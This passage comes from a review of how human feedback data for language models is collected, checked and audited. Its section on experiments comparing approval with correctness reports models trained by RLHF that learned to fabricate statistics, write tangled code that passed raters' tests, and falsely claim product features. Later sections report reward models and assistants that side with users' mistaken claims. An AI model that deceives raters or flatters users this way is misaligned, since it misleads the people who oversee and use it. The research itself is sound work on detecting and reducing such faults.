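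Comparisons and rubrics can also be combined. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that compared pairs of answers during training and turned the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone, presumably because the comparisons exposed faults that the rubric writers hadn't anticipated.

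None of these experiments trained the same model once on experts' comparisons and once on the same experts' rubric scores. Yang and colleagues have published data that would make this possible but didn't do the training.

### Instructions, pay, time and fatigue

In the clearest experiment on instructions, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*) asked 307 people to judge from pictures whether a wheelchair user could enter each of 100 buildings. They randomly gave people detailed rules, an incomplete version of the rules, or only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. The detailed rules covered steps, doorstep height and handrails on ramps.

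| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |

Incomplete rules helped very little, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the details. However, one of the researchers used the detailed rules to set the reference labels. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong, so part of the gain is agreement with the researchers' rules. Detailed rules are useful to a developer that wants contributors to apply its own policy, but they would do less for an accountant whose knowledge of tax law is out of date.

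Laux and colleagues also offered a random half of the participants a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. People offered the bonus took 27% longer per picture, whereas detailed rules increased the time by only 15% compared with the general standard.

The bonus was a weak incentive despite its size. Someone who is 78% accurate has a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Improving to 86% accuracy raises that chance to 85%, which adds only about 70p to the expected bonus. *ChatBench* (2025) compared a pilot study that paid 10 cents per correct answer with one that paid no bonus. People had slightly longer conversations when they could earn the bonus, but the results changed little. Neither experiment rules out a larger effect from better-designed bonuses or higher basic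 pay.

Checking more answers would make a bonus depend more on effort and less on luck, but the returns diminish. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a theoretical model to calculate how much a developer loses because it can't observe effort directly. In the model, quadrupling the number of gold items cuts this loss by only slightly more than half. In experiments on Prolific, they found that gold items resembling the real comparisons revealed more about people's behaviour than the usual attention checks. These experiments don't show how much better people work when they are paid more.

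*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on time pressure, in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within four seconds. The people who waited also had to justify their answers, so the delay may not have caused the whole difference. Contributors applying a developer's guidelines could likewise rely more on a rule's apparent purpose when hurried.

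In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers recovered the intended order in 71% of comparisons in the slower half of the work and 65% in the faster half. The lawyers set their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people or had easier tasks.

There is even less evidence about fatigue. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed seven people as each compared 60 pairs of stories. The fastest person took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. The fastest kept a steady pace throughout, and leaving that person out changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the slower people. This is some evidence that a fast worker isn't necessarily careless, but a steady pace can't show whether someone's judgement is getting worse.

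### Which choices have causal support

Detailed instructions have the strongest support, because Laux and colleagues assigned them at random and found a large effect. The main uncertainty is how much of that effect would carry over from labelling pictures to judging long answers. There is also good evidence that comparisons are faster than rubrics, since the same lawyers used both formats. We don't yet know whether comparisons are more accurate, because no one has tested both formats on answers of equal length.

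Expert criteria probably help most when a wrong answer looks better than the right one, as in the home-sale question, but that conclusion is based on two people and 100 comparisons. The small bonuses tested so far do little to improve accuracy. The evidence doesn't yet justify any particular rule on time limits or fatigue, so a developer that sets a maximum shift or a minimum time per item would do well to assign it at random and measure the result.

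## Experiments comparing approval with correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured false approval before and after training, using two tasks that already had reference labels.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (under 4,000 words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit provided the reference label. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

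The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in the same task. The other had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgements of code to train a reward model for it, so the researchers watched how programmers checked programs in a pilot study. The programmers wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers set the reward for code to 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests and 0 if it didn't. This reward correlated with a programmer's verdict almost as well (0.59) as another programmer's verdict did (0.63).

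Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written an answer.

| Training | Output approval rate | False approval rate | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
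| Reading, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question in the reading task had two possible answers, so both versions must have given the same wrong answer, and only the argument can have changed the raters' judgments.

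Because of this restriction, the approval identity doesn't fit these rates exactly, but the raters' errors offer another way to split the rise in approval. If accuracy stays the same, each additional wrong answer that raters approve adds one approval and one error, while each additional right answer they approve adds one approval and removes one error. As shares of all answers,

rise in approved wrong answers = (rise in approval + rise in errors)/2

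rise in approved right answers = (rise in approval − rise in errors)/2

With the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by (6.0 + 15.6)/2, or 10.8 points, and approved right answers fell by 4.8 points. With the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. In programming, they accounted for almost all of the rise. If accuracy had improved by two points, the change in approved wrong answers would be one point lower in each case, and the change in approved right answers one point higher.

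### How the models persuaded people

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly, inventing irrelevant evidence or starting with an argument for one answer and ending with an argument for the other. After training, it argued consistently for its answer, picked out passages that seemed to support that answer, and invented evidence that was more plausible, including statistics. One rater approved a wrong answer because of the made-up figures.

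The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to see. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

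As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the reference labels, so that a program, for example, had to pass every test. Correctness improved and false approval rose much less, but approval rose only slightly or fell. This was partly because the training didn't reward the reading model for writing good arguments, and its answers left raters unsure. A developer who compared approval rates would have chosen the models whose correctness hadn't improved.

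### Objections to the experiment

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The readers used their full three minutes, which is far too little time to read a passage that long. The code reward was deliberately weak, although it imitated what the programmers did.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports a more serious problem in the code behind the reading experiment. The reward models never saw the story, and the model in training saw only a short piece of it. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these pieces didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the model gave the same letter for about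 98% of its answers.

They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text therefore seems to account for most of the failure to learn. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, since the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

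In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many training systems cut long texts, and that a reward model without the story imitates supervisors who have no time to check it. Some supervision does work like that, but the original article presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and mentioned neither restriction. Its false approval rates come from real human evaluators, and they show what training can do when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to identify the correct answer. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a competent developer's training. The corrected experiment doesn't measure that size either, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation.

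*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a shopping assistant before and after it was trained for users' immediate satisfaction. When the model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its internal probabilities changed less than its claims, so it seems to have kept most of its knowledge but stopped reporting it. The model, Llama-3-8b, was also small, and customers could check only the price, so exaggeration was rewarded more than usual.

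### Preferring answers that agree

A wrong answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested this with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated the misconception, and the possible replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also favoured explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

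The agreeing answers are closer to worst cases than to typical ones, because the researchers used another reward model to pick each from 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure probably also reflects a preference for detail, since the bare corrections had none.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless project. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and truthfulness made an answer more likely to be preferred too. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

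Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) therefore used a language model to grade both the user's claim and the answers. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

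The datasets differed most where agreeing with the user was a mistake. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A general human taste for flattery can't explain that range. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own prompts, and someone who has just stated an opinion may be a poor judge of a reply that disputes it.

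### Reward models that side with the user

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on questions that each could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. One of the Skywork models switched to the user's answer least often, in 24% of cases, and an older DeBERTa model did so most often, in 63%.

The same reward models were also biased against hedging. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. The method failed for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with wrong users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

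*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar test with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt that contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They favoured correction on the rest, so the effect of training depends heavily on which mistakes users make. These tests show faults in the rewards, but they don't measure how often human raters make the same error, because language models as well as people labelled much of the data behind the rewards.

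Stronger reasoning doesn't reliably protect the finished model from wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong suggestion to each problem in three ways, which reduced models' relative performance by an average of 7%, 11% and 34%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the original problems but became highly vulnerable when the error came with a model-written justification.

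### Helping raters without leading them

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several remedies at Google DeepMind. People recruited through Prolific used online research to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

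The team then gave people nine kinds of AI help with the difficult sentences. Only search results with quoted evidence and no verdict significantly improved their average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This help improved accuracy when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people were significantly less accurate than they were without help. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts had no clear effect either way. With the evidence, majority voting and the same division of labour, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

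Practice mattered at least as much. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer that tests an assistant only on new raters may therefore keep using it after it has started to lower accuracy.

Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

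*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared critiques with other explanations. High school graduates, in groups of 25, judged DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. The researchers chose the answers so that half were correct.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
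|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% |

The identity holds in every row. Because half the answers are correct, the last column is the average of the other two. The first and third rows have the same output approval rate, even though people who saw arguments on both sides were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

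Palod and colleagues found that approval of correct answers rose by 14.6 points, while approval of wrong answers didn't rise. These results are more favourable to the model's reasoning than their conclusion that it persuades without informing. The 7.3-point fall from showing both sides could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

### More time and more expertise

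Wen and colleagues didn't test longer time limits, so their results can't show how much haste contributed. Their reference labels came from people with unlimited time, which suggests that time helps, but those people also read the passage without a persuasive wrong argument beside it.

There is some evidence that expertise helps people judge answers. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who saw only the answer, judgements were 80% accurate when people said they already knew the solution and 47% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. The groups were small, though, and people reported their own knowledge. But experts in *EduPanel* (2026) caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in AI assessments of teaching videos, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing an error and 17% after seeing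 a correct assessment, so their final ratings alone would miss many of the problems they noticed.

### Changing the reward instead

When a thorough automatic check exists, such as the programming benchmark's full test suite, a developer can leave human approval out of the reward, as Wen and colleagues did in their control.

Another option is a reward model whose biases people can see. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes one that gives each criterion in a rubric its own weight. It learned from a language model's preferences, which were based on written principles that discourage sycophancy, but it still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. A model trained with a strong penalty gave feedback that depended less on whether the user had said they liked the text, though some dependence remained.

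### When approval and correctness rise together

How much people like an adviser does not reliably indicate how accurate it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more persuasive and reliable than human ones, but true claims had the clearest advantage over false ones when the adviser was human.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, the explanations people rated best also helped them most. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI's prediction to guide them. With AI-written explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions, up from 62.5% with the prediction alone, and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, up from 27.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI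 was right 60% of the time, since

0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5

so people with its explanations did better than the AI did alone.

The difference from the science problems may come from what readers could check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can sometimes find the error in a bad explanation. Palod and colleagues chose problems their participants couldn't verify. Whether a rater could check an answer to the home-sale question might depend on the explanation. If it mentions that each spouse must have lived in the house for two years, the rater can look up that rule. An explanation that mentions only the $500,000 exclusion for couples sounds just as confident but hides the mistake.

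## Audits of finished datasets

Unlike experimenters, auditors work with finished datasets, so they cannot plant errors or control what contributors see. They look instead for signs that a judgement was unreliable: the same person later gives a different one, other people reject it, or a specialist finds a mistake in it.

### The same person, different scores

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two public datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them.

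Contributors rarely judge the same item twice, so the researchers looked for near-matches. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a vector representing its meaning, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Two prompts rated by the same person counted as similar above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. A similar pair was inconsistent if its ratings were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired ratings.

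By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves.

The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. A careful rater should rate that prompt higher, and in 106 cases raters did so by more than 15 points. The 35.7% inconsistency rate includes these cases, which make up 44% of those counted as inconsistent.

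The three pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent give a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the group's average scores for those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so many people may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

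In PRISM, people scored answers, and in 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the two answers weren't identical, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences in quality. An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate, 55%, for a pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs. That pool seems to match prompts without requiring similar answers. If so, the rate mostly shows that people like some answers better than others.

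### No opinion, or a changing one

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same question months apart were often only weakly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt.

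| Explanation | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Misreading the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 1 |

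Each case needs a different remedy. A developer should discard a score that reflects no opinion, but rewriting the question may help someone who forms an opinion on the spot. Raters could see the neutral reply about Kanye West as balanced or evasive, and developers could state in the instructions which consideration comes first. Someone who misreads the task needs a clearer screen or better training. Real preferences belong in the training data even when people disagree.

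The table can't show how common each kind of judgement is, because the researchers chose all 44 cases for being inconsistent. A person with a settled preference would usually give similar scores both times and so be left out of the sample. The classification also depends on what the researchers found plausible. They couldn't think of a reason to care about a reply to "Hello", so they classified every inconsistent score for a routine pleasantry as reflecting no opinion. But someone may have scored the reply against better or worse answers to the same prompt.

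A contributor can fail an item-by-item consistency check without guessing, while keeping much the same reading of the text. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, between five weeks and ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same function again but started it one step earlier or later. This was one person using category names without definitions, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

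Ratings and direct choices can also conflict, as they did for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two disagreed in 60% of comparisons for both human and AI judges.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured each PluriHarms contributor's consistency within themes such as self-harm or privacy, using

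inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected among randomly chosen prompts

where both variances come from the same person's ratings. The half of contributors with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. According to the researchers, removing the less consistent people changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points.

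The shift should be only about half that size, or 6.6 points, because the average for everyone lies midway between the two halves if they contain equal numbers of people. The published 18.6% also appears to combine two tests. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half alone would change about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would also change some verdicts, and comparing the two results would show how much consistency matters.

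A more basic problem with the ratio is that high values may identify people who draw distinctions within a theme as well as people who answer at random. A person who scores every prompt about self-harm at 90 has a ratio of zero. Someone who gives 20 to a request for prevention advice and 95 to a request for methods has a much higher ratio, despite reading more carefully. The same problem could also explain part of the link between consistency and harsh ratings, since someone who scores everything near the maximum has little room to vary.

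No one has shown that filtering contributors in this way produces a better model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question. They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't replace the filter by recruiting a different type of person.

### Replies to the criticism

Random contradictions may cancel out when a developer collects enough judgements. Wu's experiments with corrupted labels give this some support, because swapping 10% of the labels hardly changed how often a reward model picked the right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors won't cancel if the inconsistent people lean in one direction, as they report for PluriHarms. They are right in principle, but their evidence for a lean comes from the ratio, which may measure something else.

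A more technical reply is that statistical models such as Dawid and Skene's can already allow for unreliable contributors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could fit the inconsistencies, but object that such models treat an absent opinion and a changeable one as different amounts of noise, when a developer should discard the first and might learn something from the second. This is their best argument, though it requires a reliable way to tell the two apart, and people may classify the same case differently.

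Inattention could explain many of the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the contradictions persisted among people who had passed attention checks. This only partly rules out inattention, since people who skim can often pass an obvious check.

They also say human preferences may matter less as developers rely more on automatic checks and AI-generated feedback, but they expect people's judgements to remain important for safety and personalisation. They concede they don't know how common the problem is in the data developers actually use, or how much it affects finished models.

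Cost is a weaker objection. In their example, a project buys 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, for a total of $5,000. Showing contributors 5% of their items a second time would add 500 judgements and $250. These repeated judgements would give direct evidence of self-contradiction without the need to match similar prompts.

### Second opinions on old labels

Other auditors check whether new judges agree with the original labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares the choices in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data with those of eight highly ranked reward models. All eight models rejected the contributor's choice in 7.1% of comparisons, and five to seven rejected it in another 18.7%. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the contributor chose a reply that suggested asking the dog over one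 that suggested a bed and toys.

The two groups make up just over a quarter of the data, but their labels are not necessarily wrong, because reward models can share a mistaken preference and many of the comparisons have no clear winner. Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 comparisons, split equally among four levels of agreement with the reward models. The new judges could also rate both answers as good or both as bad, and they had to explain their decisions.

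The researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes when all eight reward models and most of the new judges rejected the original choice, but only 2% when the new judges disagreed with one another. Most of those disagreements came from subjective questions, different criteria, or different ideas of how good an answer had to be. Sometimes both answers were harmful or irrelevant, and the original contributor had to pick one anyway.

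Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset. They swapped the winner and loser wherever all eight reward models scored the labeled loser higher. They also removed comparisons from the harmlessness data if only one to three reward models matched the label, since these often had two bad answers. They kept the other disagreements, which might reflect legitimate differences in taste.

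GPT-4o judged an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, counting ties. A separate reward model also tended to score the cleaned-data model's answers higher. The Skywork team improved its own reward model by swapping labels that its checks had rejected. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that correcting clear mistakes helps. However, Yeh and colleagues used reward models to choose the corrections and AI judges to measure the result. If these systems share biases that people don't, the results would overstate the benefit of cleaning.

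### Errors in specialists' questions

Questions with definite answers are easier to audit. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test designed to be very hard for AI models. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, rejected any question that the models they tried could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed this check. Specialists then reviewed these, and the organisers narrowed them down to 2,500.

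Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had an incorrect key, and no model ever gave the same incorrect answer. All 3,500 would survive, and they would make up

3,500/13,000 = 27%

of the questions sent to reviewers.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) describes how the organisers invited the public to report mistakes until March 2025. They removed questions with confirmed errors and any that were easy to answer with a web search, then replaced some of these with questions held in reserve.

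In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 HLE questions and found that many errors remained. Outside specialists examined each question, answer and worked solution, several AI models attempted the question repeatedly, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. The experts approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, settling on a final version of each after two separate teams of specialists had proposed corrections. They couldn't establish whether the remaining 689 questions and their answers were sound.

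It would be wrong to conclude that only 668 questions had a correct answer. Many revisions affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. The published scores allow a better estimate. If correcting the questions or answers is the only thing that changes a score, then

share of questions corrected = gain on all questions / gain on corrected questions

For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95/38.04, or 26%, and for the other six models in the results table, it is between 24% and 29%. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore needed a correction that could affect the score, not counting any errors among the questions that Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle.

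One of these questions was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. Specifically, it was about what share of the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer hardware can introduce small rounding differences. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory. The original answer describes what can happen in practice, so part of the problem was that the specialist who wrote the question didn't specify whether it was about theory or practice.

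The corrections raised models' overall scores by roughly 8 to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged, so the uncorrected test still compared models fairly well. The errors would matter more in training, because a developer who used the original keys as rewards would penalise correct answers on the faulty questions.

Some of the gain may come from how the auditors looked for errors. They used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so they may have caught more errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models it tested, although the one with published results gained no more than its competitors.

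### What published papers leave out

An auditor who finds a bad label also needs to know who produced it and how. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often natural-language processing researchers report this information. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers report it |
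|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited contributors | 90.4% |
| Contributors' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Labelling guidelines | 34.1% |
| Contributors' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Contributors' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually reported whether the contributors were students, crowdworkers or the authors themselves, but seldom whether anyone had trained them. They gave fewer details when people judged a model's output than when people built a dataset. This is unfortunate because those judgements often support a paper's main claim that its model is better.

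In 2022, the field's main association introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and labelling. Reporting had already been improving, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump afterwards. The improvement slowed, but the checklist may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

Gemini's extractions matched the labels human checkers agreed on about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two people's first attempts matched each other. The sample came from a keyword search for papers that mention labelling or human evaluation, so the rates may be higher than in the field as a whole. Researchers may also have carried out checks they didn't report, such as training their contributors.

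### What outsiders can check

An auditor with only the finished data can prove that a particular answer is wrong. For example, anyone who knows the residence requirement can correct a faulty answer to the home-sale question without knowing who wrote it. To find people who contradict themselves, the auditor also needs to know which judgements came from the same person, and the dataset must include repeated or nearly identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack this information.

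To find the cause, an auditor would also need the instructions, the discarded judgements and a record of what else the annotator saw on the screen. Developers seldom publish these.

Auditors also can't estimate the error rate of a private dataset from a public one. Anthropic's current contributors may do better work than those of 2022, or face harder questions. But an auditor would need only a random sample of the private dataset. If specialists checked 200 items and found ten errors, the error rate in the whole dataset would probably be between 3% and 9%. The auditor would have to draw the sample, since a developer could otherwise pick its best items. The developer could then publish the result without revealing any questions.

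## Which subjects, languages and people the data cover

Checking the items in a dataset can't show which items are missing. For example, an error-free set of tax questions may include no questions from people who work abroad, or none in Spanish.

### How to count coverage

Coverage is usually the share of categories on a given list that have enough items. For work, most researchers take the list from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides the economy into job families, occupations and about 18,800 tasks. It also lists 41 general work activities, such as getting information.

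A dataset's measured coverage can vary widely depending on the list it is compared against. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) introduced OpenAI's test of professional work in *GDPval*. By their count, its 220 public tasks cover 71% of O*NET's skills, 63% of its work activities and 14% of the specific tasks they considered.

Measured coverage also depends on how many examples a field needs to count as covered. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) found that 43 tests of AI agents together covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. These percentages match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 work activities, so a job family seems to count as covered if it has a single example. But law has only 0.3% of the examples and management 1.4%, although most of the work in both fields is digital.

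*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted 452 tests, ten times as many, but found that they covered only 24 of the 41 activities. This is probably because it assigned whole tests to activities, whereas Wang and colleagues had a language model match each example to every activity it involved. Of the 21 tests assigned to "assisting and caring for others", one of the 24 activities, nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

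A label such as "law" can be just as misleading. The legal tasks in APEX-1, a test described in Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, are those of an associate at a big law firm, so a high score is little evidence of skill in family law or the work of a court clerk. Adding questions doesn't necessarily broaden coverage. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), one occupation has 117 questions, but they cover only one of its ten relevant kinds of work. The mix of tasks within a label also affects the score. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reward models were better at judging answers on legal knowledge and analysis than on information extraction or writing.

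### Training data and public tests

Outsiders can make these counts only for published material, which is mostly tests. A gap in the tests doesn't prove a gap in the training data, since a developer may have privately bought thousands of tasks from court clerks. Wang and colleagues argue that tests influence what developers train agents to do, so tests and training data probably overlap in coverage, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

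Public chatbot conversations are one source of training prompts. NVIDIA used real users' prompts for HelpSteer3, which covers general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) searched about 4.5 million public conversations for work-related requests. It found at least 50 usable requests for 143 of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, or 7%, and estimated that an exhaustive search would raise this to 39%. People seldom ask chatbots for help with work they don't expect a chatbot to do, so a developer that relies on users' prompts will keep missing many of the same subjects.

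### Mercor's map of the US economy
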